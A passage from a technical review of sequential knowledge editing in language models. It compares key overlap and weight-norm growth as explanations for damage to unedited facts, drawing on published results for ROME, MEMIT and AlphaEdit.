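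A rising norm ratio alongside falling accuracy is also weak evidence about causes because residuals δᵢ that keep pointing the same way can increase both the norm and the disturbance of bystanders. The squared disturbance of a bystander contains the terms pᵢpⱼ(δᵢ · δⱼ), and the squared norm of the total change contains (uᵢ · uⱼ)(δᵢ · δⱼ). The two can therefore rise together even if the norm itself does no harm.

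However, shared keys do not guarantee that the weight norm grows. If two edits have the same key and the same target value, the second has a residual of zero and leaves the weights unchanged. The norm keeps growing only if the search for target values keeps adding to what earlier edits wrote, as in the feedback loop that Liu, Zhu and colleagues describe.

Even when a method prevents damage, the cause can remain unclear. In *More Edits, More Stable*, Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied lifelong normalization, a step in several recent editors that takes running statistics from all edits so far and uses them to center and rescale the gradients used to compute each update. Under several assumptions, they prove that the expected size of each update stays bounded. They also prove that the expected interference between two updates depends on the product of a value-side and a key-side alignment,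 and that it fades for unrelated edits.

Their measurements over 20,000 zsRE edits fit this account. In GPT-J, editors with lifelong normalization kept the cosine between consecutive updates close to zero. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the update sizes of these editors stayed bounded while AlphaEdit's grew steadily. In a separate run of up to 30,000 edits, these editors also largely preserved Llama's scores on five general language tasks. But because the editors limited both interference and update size, these results can't show which one mattered. Bounding each update also doesn't bound the total change, since even n perpendicular updates of norm 1 add up to a change of norm √n.

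Removing the normalization doesn't show which cause is responsible for the damage. Without it, the edited Mistral-7B scored 39.13% on efficacy and 41.61% on locality, almost the same as the unedited model's 39.14% and 41.62%. Ma and colleagues describe this result as a dramatic collapse, but the edits seem to have had almost no effect, good or bad.

### ROME's single-edit collapse

The clearest case of key geometry producing a huge update came from a programming error in ROME. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli, 2024) found that editing certain facts with ROME immediately made a model unusable. This happened even when such a fact was the first edit, so accumulated damage was not the cause. These "disabling edits" moved the weights about a thousand times as far as other edits did. The paper called them a fundamental limitation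 of ROME, but *Rebuilding ROME* (Gupta, Baskaran and Anumanchipalli, 2024) and *Understanding the Collapse of LLMs in Model Editing* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2024, also known as *The Fall of ROME*) soon traced them to its code.

ROME's published formula uses one key throughout, kₑ, which is an average over several texts that put random words before the subject. In some places, the code instead used k′, the key from the original prompt without those words:

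ΔW = (vₑ − Wk′)(C⁻¹kₑ)ᵀ / (kₑᵀC⁻¹k′)

The denominator should have been kₑᵀC⁻¹kₑ. The code's denominator equals this value multiplied by p(kₑ, k′), the overlap between two keys for the same subject. Apart from a change in the residual, the code therefore divided the correct update by this overlap. This does little harm when the two keys are similar and p is close to 1. But if p is 0.01, the update is 100 times too large, and a bystander with an overlap of 0.02 moves by twice the length of the residual.

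Yang and colleagues compared disabling edits with 1,000 normal ones. They split the update into its numerator, a matrix, and its denominator, a single number. They also measured perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting ordinary text. The table shows the average sizes of the numerator and denominator, and the highest perplexity after any disabling edit.

| Measure | GPT-2 XL | GPT-J | Llama-2-7B |
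|---|---|---|---|
| Numerator, disabling edits | 168.55 | 140.27 | 4.57 |
| Numerator, normal edits | 79.91 | 88.69 | 16.52 |
| Denominator, disabling edits | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| Denominator, normal edits | 9.60 | 12.78 | 2.63 |
| Perplexity before editing | 68.77 | 49.04 | 33.18 |
| Perplexity with original code | 26,084.66 | 25,909.24 | 10,574.76 |
| Perplexity with one kind of key | 70.71 | 51.77 | 33.20 |

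The denominators were more than 200 times smaller for disabling edits. The numerators were at most about twice as large, and in Llama-2-7B they were smaller.

In GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, almost all the disabling edits had a one-word subject at the very start of the prompt. The first token can't attend to any other token, and in these models its key is very different from the key of the same word later in a text. Llama-2, Llama-3 and Mistral avoid this because they insert a special token before the prompt. When Yang and colleagues removed that token, these models collapsed too. Llama-2-7B had 21 disabling edits of its own among CounterFact's 21,919 records, all with subjects ending in a period, but Yang and colleagues don't explain why.

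Yang and colleagues prevented the collapse by using the averaged key everywhere, but efficacy on the edits that had previously caused it was only 5% in GPT-2 XL, 31% in GPT-J and 19% in Llama-2-7B. Low overlap explains this as well. The editor wrote the change for kₑ, but the test prompts produced k′, on which the change had little effect. Putting random text before the test prompts raised efficacy to 100%, 100% and 91%, respectively.

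The fix did not end spillover. After 5,000 sequential edits to GPT-J, Gupta, Baskaran and Anumanchipalli measured an efficacy of 62.4% with the original code and 97.9% with the corrected code. Locality rose only from 52.1% to 59.5%, compared with 80.6% when they applied each edit separately to a fresh model. Update sizes also kept growing, though smoothly. Anyone using older ROME results as evidence about gradual damage should check which version of the code produced them.

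Correcting the code in this way changes little besides the size of the update. The direction C⁻¹kₑ stays the same, and so does every bystander's overlap with kₑ. The drop in perplexity from about 26,000 to 71 therefore shows that a large enough update can wreck a model at overlaps that would be harmless with a smaller update. It doesn't show that size can do damage without overlap, because the output for a key with zero overlap would not have changed in either case. The excess size also came from the keys, but the problem was too little overlap between two keys for the same subject, not too much between keys for different facts.

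### Five causal structures

At least five structures could link overlap, norm growth and damage:

- Overlap alone: overlapping edits disturb bystanders, and the norm rises as a harmless by-product.
- Norm alone: a larger edited matrix harms the model whatever direction the edits take.
- A product: damage depends on |p| · ‖δ‖, so the effect of each factor depends on the other.
- Norm as the route: overlapping edits reinforce each other and enlarge the weights, and the larger weights do the damage.
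- A separate norm effect: besides any direct disturbance, the edited layer's larger outputs weaken the rest of the residual stream when layer normalization rescales it.

The claim that norm growth alone causes the damage can't be literally true within the edited layer, because the layer returns the same value for a key that has no overlap with the update, however large the update is. A more defensible claim is that, after many edits, the total change affects so many ordinary keys that its direction hardly matters.

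The layer-normalization effect that Gupta, Prateepamornkul and colleagues proposed is separate because it arises after the edited layer. Suppose a stream vector is (1, 1), where the first entry comes from other layers and carries the bystander fact, and the second comes from the edited layer. Rescaled to length 1, it becomes (0.71, 0.71). If editing raises the second entry to 7, the rescaled vector is (0.14, 0.99). Later modules then receive the first entry at a fifth of its former strength, even though the edit did not change that entry directly.

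Overlap still contributes to this, because the edited layer's output for a token can grow only if the edits overlap with that token's key. But the token doesn't have to be the bystander's subject, so a fact whose own key has zero overlap could be damaged because other words in the prompt have keys that do overlap.

If overlap alone or norm growth alone causes the damage, only one of the two explanations is correct. In the other three structures, the explanations are complementary. If damage depends on the product of overlap and norm, it cannot be divided into a share for each. If overlap causes damage by increasing the norm, limiting norm growth would prevent the damage even if the keys still overlapped. If the norm has a separate effect, it makes sense to ask how much each cause contributes. These structures can also combine, for example if the product determines the disturbance in the edited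 layer and layer normalization adds to the damage later.

A single successful intervention therefore rules out very little. If damage falls when an editor limits norm growth, that is evidence against overlap being the only cause, but overlap may still contribute. The same applies to norm growth if damage falls when an editor removes overlap. Even these conclusions require the intervention to leave the other variable unchanged, which it often won't. For instance, protecting the keys of past edits can raise or lower the cumulative norm.

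## The damage each explanation predicts, and how to measure it

Overlap and norm growth can both lower a locality score, but they should harm different facts at different times. Overlap acts from the first edit and mainly harms facts whose keys resemble the edited key. Norm dominance, in which enlarged layers outweigh the rest of the residual stream, should do little at first and later harm almost everything. Comparing damage across groups of bystander facts therefore gives evidence about the cause without changing the editor.

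### Predictions

| Pattern | If overlap is the cause | If norm dominance is the cause | Separates them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damage after one edit | Clear for some facts, because each value moves by pδ at once | Little, because one edit barely changes the edited layer's share of the stream | Yes |
| Facts that suffer most | Those with high p, because their values move furthest | Facts of every kind, because rescaling weakens what all other layers contribute | Yes, early in a sequence |
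| Other facts about the edited subject | Worst affected, because their p is close to 1 | Little worse than the rest, because the edited layer's output grows on most text | Yes |
| Wrong answers | Shift toward the edit's new answer, because values move along δ | Shift toward whatever the edited layers now produce on most text | Yes, after few edits |
| Different facts edited, same norm ratio | Damage moves to other bystanders, because p depends on the edited key | Damage stays about the same, because only size matters | Yes |
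| Scores on general tasks | Fall as small overlaps add up | Fall as the edited layers' share of the output rises | No |
| More edits | More damage, because the interference sum has more terms | More damage, because the norm keeps growing | No |
| Longer residuals | More damage, because every term is longer | More damage, because longer residuals usually enlarge the weights more | No |

Many papers report only the patterns in the last three rows, which fit both explanations equally well.

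The contrast between graded and widespread damage also fades over a long sequence of edits because small overlaps add up, so the first few edits give the most informative measurements. ROME's programming error is an exception to the first row, because it made a single edit large enough to wreck the model.

### Choosing the bystanders

A test needs at least six groups of prompts.

| Group | How to choose it | Why it is useful |
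|---|---|---|
| Same subject | Other facts about the edited subject, such as Mayakovsky's birthplace | Shows the damage when p is close to 1 |
| Same relation | The same kind of fact about other subjects, such as other poets' native languages | Shows whether a shared type of question matters without a shared key |
| High p, different subject | The highest values of p in a large pool of facts | Separates overlap from a shared subject |
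| Low p | Facts with p close to zero | Damage here is hard to explain by overlap at the subject's name |
| General tasks | MMLU questions and ordinary text | Shows how widely the damage has spread |
| Bias and refusal prompts | Prompts about social groups, and harmful and harmless requests | Shows whether edits change behavior as well as facts |

Facts about the same subject differ from other bystanders in ways besides p. A change to one of them may even be correct, as when a new team implies a new league. The third group avoids this problem. Hu and colleagues found suitable pairs in the first layer of GPT-2 Small, such as the Nokia N70 and N80 phones, with an overlap of 0.61. Such pairs are rare in larger models, so the pool of candidates has to be large. The search takes little compute because each candidate needs only one key. The keys should come from the layer that the editor changes,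 because two names with nearly the same key in the first layer may have different keys in later layers.

The high-p and low-p groups should also match in the kind of fact and in the model's initial confidence. If the model barely gets a fact right, a small disturbance is enough to make it fail, whatever the fact's key.

### What to record

For each bystander fact, the basic measure is the change in the log-probability of the answer the model gave before editing. This is better than using a reference answer, which the unedited model often doesn't give. Liu, Xu and colleagues add two measures that detect a move toward any other answer. One is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the model's next-token probabilities before and after the edit, which is zero when they are identical. The other is the share of the k most likely tokens before the edit that are still among the k most likely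 after it. Both use the prediction at the end of the question, so the first words of a known answer can't help the model predict the rest.

After one edit to one layer, every bystander's value moves along the line of δ because the update has rank one, so this movement can't distinguish the two explanations. A more informative test of the damage's direction is whether the edit's new answer gains more log-probability than other wrong answers do. In the earlier Michael Jordan example, suppose that the log-probability of "baseball" on the Kobe Bryant prompt rises by 2, while those of "tennis" and "golf" rise by 0.5 on average. The difference of 1.5 is specific to the edit, and the remaining 0.5 is a general loss of confidence in basketball.

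The record for each edit should include:

- p for every bystander, with the editor's own C, and the length of the residual;
- the actual displacement of every bystander's value, ‖(Wₙ − W₀)k‖, in each edited layer;
- the norm ratio of each edited matrix;
- the activation share, which is the norm of the edited layers' outputs divided by the total across all modules.

Gupta, Prateepamornkul and colleagues calculated the activation share for each text and then averaged the shares, which keeps a few texts with very large activations from dominating the result. The texts should stay the same throughout the sequence.

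### Fitting damage against overlap

The obvious analysis is to correlate damage with p across a random sample of bystanders, but this can miss a real effect. Let g be the gradient of a bystander's log-probability with respect to its value, which gives the direction that would help the right answer most. A small displacement pδ then changes the log-probability by about

Δ log P ≈ p (g · δ)

If p is 0.1 and g · δ is −3, the log-probability falls by 0.3 and the answer loses about a quarter of its probability. If g · δ is +3, the log-probability rises by 0.3. Across many unrelated facts these gains and losses tend to cancel, and the average damage that remains grows roughly with p². A plot of average damage against p should therefore be almost flat near zero and steeper further out. Because most values of p are close to zero, a random sample falls almost entirely on the flat part. Choosing similar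 numbers of bystanders from each range of |p| and comparing the averages is better.

For a sequence of edits, one simple model of the damage to bystander j after n edits is

Dⱼₙ = aₙ + b dⱼₙ² + c mⱼ + error

Here D is the fall in log-probability, d is the displacement of the bystander's value, and m is the lead of its original answer over the runner-up before editing, minus the average lead. The intercept aₙ is the expected damage to a bystander with an average lead whose value has not moved. It includes every effect that is the same for all bystanders after n edits, including that of the norm ratio, so b reflects only differences between bystanders.

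Overlap predicts a positive b and an intercept near zero. Norm dominance predicts an intercept that rises with the activation share. A rising intercept isn't conclusive, though, because other words in the prompt may have keys that overlap with the edits. A tester can check for this by calculating the displacement at every token and repeating the fit with the largest value.

Hu and colleagues did not sort the unrelated facts in their editing experiment by p, so their results can't show whether the facts with the most overlap failed first.

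### Which facts suffer after one edit

The clearest evidence comes from small models trained only on invented facts. In *Understanding the Side Effects of Rank-One Knowledge Editing*, Takahashi, Kamoda and colleagues (2025) trained models with the GPT-2 architecture on facts that linked 200 entities through 50 relations. Each fact had one token each for the subject, relation and object. There were two sets of facts, one with links spread evenly across entities and one in which a few entities had many more links than the rest, as in real data. The models learned at least 99% of the facts.

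The researchers then made single edits with ROME and counted how many other facts survived. They also measured the update magnitude, which is how far the edit moves a fact's value (pδ as a signed length).

| Links and model size | Same-subject facts kept | Same-relation facts kept | Update magnitude, same subject | Update magnitude, same relation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even, 6 layers | 57.2% | 99.96% | 19.2 | 3.8 |
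| Even, 12 layers | 39.6% | 99.75% | 8.4 | 5.3 |
| Even, 24 layers | 35.9% | 99.05% | 7.3 | 5.7 |
| Uneven, 6 layers | 47.6% | 99.86% | 6.4 | 3.1 |
| Uneven, 12 layers | 24.8% | 99.93% | 5.8 | 3.8 |
| Uneven, 24 layers | 16.5% | 99.80% | 5.9 | 4.7 |

Overlap predicts that a single edit will spare other subjects but ruin most facts about its own. The subject is always the first token, which later tokens can't influence, so facts that use the same name for a subject have exactly the same key and p is 1. Norm dominance gives no reason to expect this contrast.

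The magnitudes fit less well. In the 24-layer model with uneven links, same-relation facts moved about 80% as far on average as same-subject facts, yet almost all of them survived. Takahashi and colleagues argue that same-subject facts are damaged more because they move farther, but a 20% gap seems too small to explain such a difference in survival. Averages could hide large differences between individual facts, which is another reason to fit damage fact by fact.

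p also can't explain why some facts about the edited subject survive, since it is the same for all of them. In all six models, the relations of the facts that changed were more similar to the edited relation than those of the facts that survived. This makes sense if a change in value that produces a new answer for one relation also affects similar relations. Another of the study's predictors, "knowledge distortion", is less useful. It measures how far the edit moves a fact's final vector relative to how far it moves the subject's vector, so it partly measures the damage it is meant to predict.

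After editing, the 12-layer model with even links gave a third answer, neither the original nor the edit's new one, for at least half of the same-subject facts. The original answer remained more probable than the new one for 89.8% of these facts, but the model still gave it for only 39.6%. Comparing only those two answers would miss these errors. Movement along δ inside the edited layer therefore doesn't guarantee movement toward the new answer in the output, so the fourth prediction in the table of patterns is weaker than it first appears.

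Takahashi and colleagues also compared how far each edit moved its own subject's vector, which is essentially the length of δ, with the fall in accuracy. The rank correlation was between 0.30 and 0.71 in five models and about zero in the sixth. This fits damage that depends on both overlap and residual length. In the models with uneven links, the number of links a subject had predicted the fall even better, with correlations of 0.82 to 0.94. But if each edit ruins a similar share of its subject's facts, editing a subject with more facts will reduce accuracy more under almost any explanation.

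These experiments used one editor and single-token names. *Efficiently Quantifying and Mitigating Ripple Effects in Model Editing* (2024) reports that in ordinary language models, even a leading editor severely affected 16.51% of unrelated facts. The heavy-tailed distribution of p would produce a badly affected minority like this, but so would low initial confidence in a minority of facts.

### Gradient similarity and ripple effects

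Gradients can be used to predict how far a fact's value moves and whether the move affects its answer. In *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?*, Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2024) calculated the gradient of each answer's probability with respect to the model's weights. Their measure, GradSim, is the cosine between the gradients for the edited fact and a related fact.

Its connection with key overlap is easy to derive for one weight matrix and one token. The gradient for a fact is then proportional to gkᵀ, with g the gradient with respect to the value, as before. The cosine between two such matrices is

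cos(g₁k₁ᵀ, g₂k₂ᵀ) = cos(g₁, g₂) · cos(k₁, k₂)

GradSim is therefore high only if the keys are similar and the same change in value would help both answers. It uses raw keys rather than whitened ones, so the second factor is not exactly p.

Qin and colleagues tested ROME and MEMIT on GPT-2 XL and Llama-2-7B with RippleEdits, a benchmark of facts related to an edited fact. GradSim correlated strongly (up to 0.85) with how well an edit carried over to facts that should change with it. They found no significant correlation between GradSim and the change in log-probability for facts that should stay the same.

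The second result matters more for spillover. Qin and colleagues take it to confirm that GradSim is specific to wanted changes, but it also means that GradSim did not predict which facts the edits damaged. This is only weak evidence against overlap, because the facts meant to stay the same largely concern the edited subject. Their keys are therefore all similar, and the test leaves out most of the range of p.

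In some of their examples, the models give the edit's new answer to other questions. After an edit changed Leonardo DiCaprio's citizenship to Syrian, the models tended to answer "Syria" when asked what language he speaks. They also completed "Leonardo DiCaprio is not a citizen of" with "Syria". Key overlap predicts such errors because these prompts all contain the edited subject. The examples don't show how often the new answer spreads to other subjects.

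### Representation shattering

One set of experiments found widespread damage after a single edit, which neither explanation predicts in its simple form. In *Representation Shattering in Transformers*, Nishi, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) trained a two-layer transformer on 2,048 invented entities arranged in three circular orders. The relations linked each entity to its neighbors up to four places away in either direction. When the researchers projected the trained model's internal vectors onto a plane, the entities formed a ring in the right order.

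They then used ROME to replace an entity's true neighbor with one a few places further along the circle. The table shows the average results for relations that the editor was supposed to preserve. Distortion is the change in the distances between all pairs of entity vectors, relative to the original distances.

| Distance between old and new answer | Change in recall accuracy (percentage points) | Distortion |
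|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.91 | 1.80 |
| 2 | −66.70 | 20.84 |
| 3 | −75.49 | 25.32 |
| 4 | −75.42 | 27.28 |

Nishi and colleagues call this distortion "representation shattering". Even edits that corrected a mistake lowered accuracy by about 22 points on average. Across these edits, distortion accounted for about 90% of the variation in accuracy (r² = 0.905).

The breadth of the damage differs from the pattern Takahashi and colleagues found. At distance 3, accuracy fell by 77 points on relations in the edited circle and by about 76 points on relations in the other two circles. Norm dominance could explain such uniform damage, but normally only after many edits. Overlap could explain it if the edited key overlapped with nearly every other key, which is possible in a small model.

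One of their comparisons rules out differences in p as the whole cause. They took the fact that a certain relation links entity 1154 to entity 567 and replaced the answer with entities at different distances. The edited key and its overlap with every bystander were the same each time, so the greater damage at longer distances must have come from the residual's length or direction. This is consistent with damage that depends on overlap multiplied by size, but it doesn't separate the effect of length from that of direction.

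The distortion figures suggest that length increased, provided they are plain ratios, as the formula implies. A value of 27.28 would then mean that distances between entities grew at least 26-fold overall, because shrinking every distance to zero would give a distortion of only 1. The edit would have enlarged the whole arrangement as well as rearranging it. If the figures are percentages, the distortion was much milder and this inference fails.

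Nishi and colleagues found a similar trend in Llama 3 8B Instruct. They used MEMIT to make 36 false edits about the order of the months, such as changing the answer for eight months after January from September to August, July or June. Reasoning scores fell gradually as the false answers moved further from the true ones, and the ring formed by the months became more distorted. The edits concerned the same months in the same order each time, so this comparison also points to the residuals as the cause.

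The researchers attribute the fragility partly to superposition. Their comparisons vary the distance between answers rather than key overlap, so this remains an interpretation. Someone could test it by repeating the edits and recording p, the residual length and the norm ratio for each.

### Bias and refusals

Edits to ordinary facts can change how a model treats social groups. *Flex Tape Can't Fix That* (2024) measured how edits to GPT-J changed its confidence in correct facts about people of different races, genders and regions. Fine-tuning, MEMIT and MEND (which uses a trained network to produce edits) all reduced this confidence, but more for some groups than others. Fine-tuning did the most harm, especially for people from North America and Europe. MEMIT and MEND also reduced confidence in facts about the languages spoken by people from those regions. After edits to citizenship or place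 of birth, fine-tuning and MEND slightly reduced confidence in facts about women.

A single biased edit may be enough to increase bias. *Can Editing LLMs Inject Harm?* (2024) found that inserting one biased sentence with ROME or fine-tuning raised bias scores for other types of bias too. ROME changed Llama-3-8B's scores on four tests of knowledge and reasoning by less than half a point on average. Norm dominance is an unlikely explanation for a change that appears after one edit and leaves general abilities intact. Overlap is more plausible, especially if prompts about different groups have similar keys, and computing p is an easy way to check.

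The evidence about safety after many edits is mixed. *Should We Really Edit Language Models?* (2024) measured safety with ToxiGen, a collection of toxic and harmless statements about minority groups, and TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Even a few dozen edits could worsen the results for most editors, but many had better scores after 100. Steady growth in the weight norm doesn't easily explain an improvement. Neither dataset measures how often a model refuses harmful requests.

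*Can Factual Opinions Be Edited (Manipulated) in Large Language Models?* (2026) comes closer to the grouping needed here because it scores locality separately by figure and by issue. Fine-tuning methods scored poorly on both. This resembles damage to both same-subject and same-relation bystanders, but the formula for p describes closed-form edits and doesn't apply directly to fine-tuning.

No published study appears to relate changes in bias or refusals to either p or the norm ratio. The same measurements would work for prompts that test bias or refusals, but the displacement has to be calculated at every token because a request or a sentence about a group may have no single subject. Refusals should be measured on both harmful and harmless requests, since counting only refusals of harmful requests would make a model that refuses everything look like an improvement.

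### How scores hide damage

A model's locality score can look normal even when its behavior has changed almost completely. Liu, Xu and colleagues made 2,000 edits at once to Llama-3-8B-Instruct with each of ten editors. On zsRE, the usual token-by-token locality score was 38.6% before editing and 36.7% after editing with RLEdit. But the edited model's most likely next token matched the original model's on only 1.65% of questions. MEMIT raised the locality score to 43.3%, even though it changed the most likely token on 54% of questions.

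The locality score also changes little when protection is weakened. When the researchers reduced MEMIT's preservation weight λ by a factor of 10,000, the average disturbance of protected keys rose by several orders of magnitude. On CounterFact, locality fell only from 89.7% to 87.1%, while agreement on the most likely token fell from 95.4% to 74.1%. A regression with the locality score as its outcome could easily miss a real effect of displacement.

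Agreement on the next token has the opposite weakness, because it counts harmless changes as damage. Thousands of question-and-answer edits may teach a model to answer more briefly, which changes its first word without removing any knowledge. Briefer answers could also be why some zsRE scores rise after editing. Checking the full answers in a sample would show how much of the change comes from lost knowledge.

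A combined score can also mislead. Gupta, Prateepamornkul and colleagues report an overall score of 50.1 for Llama-3-8B after 10,000 MEMIT edits, which could suggest that the model works half the time, but the edits had left its efficacy and locality near chance. A high locality score doesn't guarantee that general abilities survive either, since a model can have one and still score at chance on MMLU.

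Standard scores can also miss problems after one edit. *Diagnosing Hidden Instabilities in Model Editing via Uncertainty Quantification* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an edit about whether the basketball player Klay Thompson had changed teams. The edit scored perfectly on success and locality. But when the edited model was asked whether Stephen Curry had changed teams, its answer no longer included the fact that he had played only for the Golden State Warriors, and it credited him with a championship with the Toronto Raptors. According to the paper, the standard scores usually depend on the first generated token, so an answer can begin correctly and then go wrong without lowering the score.

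To detect this, they worded each question in six ways and sampled five answers to each wording. They converted the answers to vectors that represent their meaning. One part of their uncertainty measure is the average distance of answers from the center of their group, where each group contains the answers to one wording. The other part is the average distance between the centers of different groups. The total is the mean of the two, and the result is its relative change after editing:

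ΔU = (U_after − U_before) / U_before

Uncertainty rose for every combination of model, dataset and editor the researchers tested. For ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit, the increase ranged from 12% to 86%. The researchers attribute the increase to interference from the edits. Their upper bound on a single edit's disturbance multiplies size by overlap, as the displacement formula does.

The measurements support a narrower conclusion, because uncertainty also rose by 16% to 79% with IKE, which places the new fact in the prompt and leaves the weights unchanged. Changes to the weights therefore aren't necessary for the increase. The questions are also about the edited fact itself, so much of the rise may reflect poor learning of the new answer rather than damage to other facts.

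Their comparison with human judgments is also limited. Human graders scored answers to 20 main questions and related questions on a scale from 0 to 5, and average scores fell after editing with all three methods. But uncertainty rose more with ROME than with MEMIT, while human scores fell more with MEMIT on average. Scores before editing also differed between the methods, from 3.05 to 3.90 on the main questions. No editor had yet changed the model, so either the questions or the grading must have varied.

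The method would be more useful for identifying causes if researchers applied it to bystanders with high and low p and used an in-context method such as IKE as a control. If the increase was larger for high-p bystanders, but only when the weights changed, that would be good evidence of overlap.

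## Tests that remove key overlap

If key overlap causes spillover, removing it should protect bystander facts even while the weights keep growing. The most successful method so far protects the keys of past edits, and it can keep a model working through thousands of edits that would otherwise ruin it. But it usually slows weight growth too. The other methods also change more than overlap, so a good result with any of them is hard to attribute to reduced overlap alone.

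### Choosing edits and bystanders with little overlap

The simplest test is to select which facts to edit, without changing the editor. The tester computes keys for a large pool of facts in the unedited model, then picks edits whose p is close to zero with each other and with one group of bystanders. A second group of bystanders has high p with some of the edits. The tester questions the same edited model about both groups, so the weight norm can't explain a difference between them.

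*Keys to Robust Edits* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2024) derives a simple condition, kₑᵀC⁻¹k = 0, under which an edit does not change another fact. Its measurements on Llama-2 also show why the tester has to compute p rather than guess it. The keys for Michael Jordan and Kobe Bryant overlap, although the names look nothing alike. Rewording a subject's name or shuffling its tokens cut the whitened similarity with the original key from 1 to below 0.4, sometimes to the level of a random key. Adding 512 tokens of unrelated text left the similarity anywhere from 0.2 to 0.9. The tester should therefore compute p using keys from the exact prompts in the test.

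Choosing edits by their keys can also change the size of the edits. Yan and colleagues show that if an edit has to work for several wordings, the new value must be larger when the keys for those wordings are less similar. The sets of edits being compared should therefore have similar residual lengths and update norms.

Even carefully selected edits have small key overlaps, which can add up over a long sequence of edits, and their keys may still overlap at other words in the prompt. The selection also has to exclude multiple edits to one subject, which, according to *MEMIT-Merge* (2025), force the MLP to map one key to two values. Real updates often change several facts about a person or company at once, so results from a low-overlap set may be too optimistic.

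### Projecting updates away from protected keys

AlphaEdit is designed to remove overlap with all the knowledge already stored in the model. Fang and colleagues compute the eigenvectors of K₀K₀ᵀ, where K₀ contains the keys of the 100,000 sampled facts. They discard every eigenvector with an eigenvalue above 0.01, because ordinary keys use those directions. The remaining eigenvectors form the columns of Û, and the projector is P = ÛÛᵀ. Multiplying an update by P restricts it to the remaining directions. If PK₀ were exactly zero, the outputs for all the sampled keys would stay the same.

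The full update is

ΔW = R KₑᵀP (KₚKₚᵀP + KₑKₑᵀP + I)⁻¹

where Kₚ holds the keys of past edits and I comes from a penalty on the size of the update. The corresponding MEMIT formula has K₀K₀ᵀ in place of I and no P. Comparing the two editors therefore tests a projector plus a size penalty against MEMIT's own protection of the sampled keys.

Fang and colleagues made 2,000 CounterFact edits in batches of 100.

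| Model | Locality before editing | Locality, MEMIT | Locality, AlphaEdit | Efficacy, MEMIT | Efficacy, AlphaEdit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 89.48% | 51.56% | 67.88% | 65.65% | 98.90% |
| GPT-J | 83.11% | 63.64% | 75.48% | 98.55% | 99.75% |
| GPT-2 XL | 78.53% | 60.50% | 66.39% | 94.70% | 99.50% |

AlphaEdit did better on both measures in all three models, and Llama-3-8B kept its original scores on six language tasks through 3,000 edits. Locality still fell by 8 to 22 points, so the projection did not protect all the neighboring facts.

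### Less overlap can mean a larger edit

Suppose an editor has to change the edited key's output by exactly δ, using only the directions that P allows. The smallest update that does this is

ΔW = δ(Pkₑ)ᵀ / ‖Pkₑ‖²

The restricted update has norm ‖δ‖/‖Pkₑ‖, compared with ‖δ‖/‖kₑ‖ without the restriction. If kₑ has length 1 and a quarter of its squared length lies in the permitted subspace, ‖Pkₑ‖ is 0.5 and the norm of the update doubles.

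The overlap with some bystanders rises too. Suppose kₑ = (0.87, 0.5), C = I, and P keeps only the second axis. The overlap with a protected bystander at (1, 0) falls from 0.87 to zero. But the overlap with a bystander at (0, 1) rises from 0.5 to 2, so its value moves four times as far as it would without projection. Projection therefore protects the sampled keys but increases the overlap with any key that lies mostly in the permitted directions.

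AlphaEdit's size penalty changes this result because the editor no longer has to reach δ exactly. For a first edit, the formula reduces to ΔW = δ(Pkₑ)ᵀ/(1 + ‖Pkₑ‖²). In the same example, the projection lowers the norm of the update from 0.5‖δ‖ to 0.4‖δ‖, but the edited key's output moves by 20% of δ instead of 50%. Since projection makes the update larger in an exact editor but weakens the edit in a penalized one, a tester should report both update size and efficacy.

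### What AlphaEdit's projector does in practice

Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) found in *FisherEdit* that the usual projector removes very little because it is almost the identity matrix in the models they edited. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, only a few dozen of the 14,336 key directions have eigenvalues above the threshold. When they switched off the projector and kept the size penalty, efficacy, paraphrase and locality scores hardly changed across most penalty strengths.

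The size penalty mattered much more. With a strength of 10⁻⁵, AlphaEdit's updates grew by many orders of magnitude over the sequence and its scores collapsed, even with the projector in place. The updates stayed bounded at strengths of 10⁻³ and above. Between 10⁻³ and 1, the average of the three scores varied by less than 2 points in each of three models, so AlphaEdit needs some penalty but is not sensitive to its exact strength within that range.

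Yang and colleagues conclude that AlphaEdit preserves knowledge mainly by limiting the size of its updates. Their conclusion seriously weakens AlphaEdit's success as evidence for the overlap explanation. It doesn't refute that explanation, because a projector that removes almost nothing is a poor test of it. Both versions of the editor also protected the keys of past edits, which could account for part of the benefit.

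The result was clearer when Yang and colleagues strengthened the projector P by lowering the threshold so that it removed more directions. Locality improved, but efficacy and paraphrase scores fell sharply. The calculation above predicts this for an editor with a size penalty. Some of the gain in locality may come from weaker edits.

*BetaEdit* (Liu, Liu and Li, 2026) points out that K₀K₀ᵀ normally has full rank, so all its eigenvalues are positive and its null space contains only the zero vector. ROME relies on the same property when it inverts C. A better threshold would therefore not produce a true null space. AlphaEdit treats small eigenvalues as zero, so PK₀ is not exactly zero and every edit slightly changes the outputs for the sampled keys.

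Liu and colleagues call this change knowledge leakage and measure it as ‖(W + ΔW)K₀ − V₀‖, where V₀ holds the original outputs. They tracked it over 2,000 sequential CounterFact edits to Llama-3-8B. Leakage grew with AlphaEdit whether or not the editor protected past keys, and it was often higher than with MEMIT, probably because AlphaEdit drops MEMIT's penalty on changes to the sampled keys and relies on a projector that blocks only a few dozen directions. Leakage equals the norm of ΔW C^(1/2), so, like any average over ordinary text, it can't separate the effect of key overlap from the effect of the size of ΔW.

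The projector is also only approximate because it comes from a finite set of keys, as *FedAlphaEdit* (2026) notes. *Do Text Edits Generalize to Visual Generation?* (2026), which applies AlphaEdit to models that produce both text and images, warns that a finite sample can make a direction look unused when it isn't. It also warns that ordinary keys can occupy so much of the space that the projector blocks the edit. Its solution is to soften the projector by mixing P with the identity, using a setting α that runs from 0 (no projection) to 1 (full projection).

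That setting could help identify the cause of the damage. If overlap with the sampled keys is the cause, damage to the matching facts should fall steadily as α rises, provided edit strength and update size stay the same. Some newer editors combine methods, which makes this comparison harder. *LOKI* (2026), for instance, projects updates onto the null space of the weight matrix itself and also restricts their norm.

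No projector of this kind controls the direction of the residuals. P acts on keys and cannot rotate a value, as *On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing* shows for edits across languages. If edits keep pushing in the same direction, any remaining overlap will add up.

### Protecting the keys of past edits

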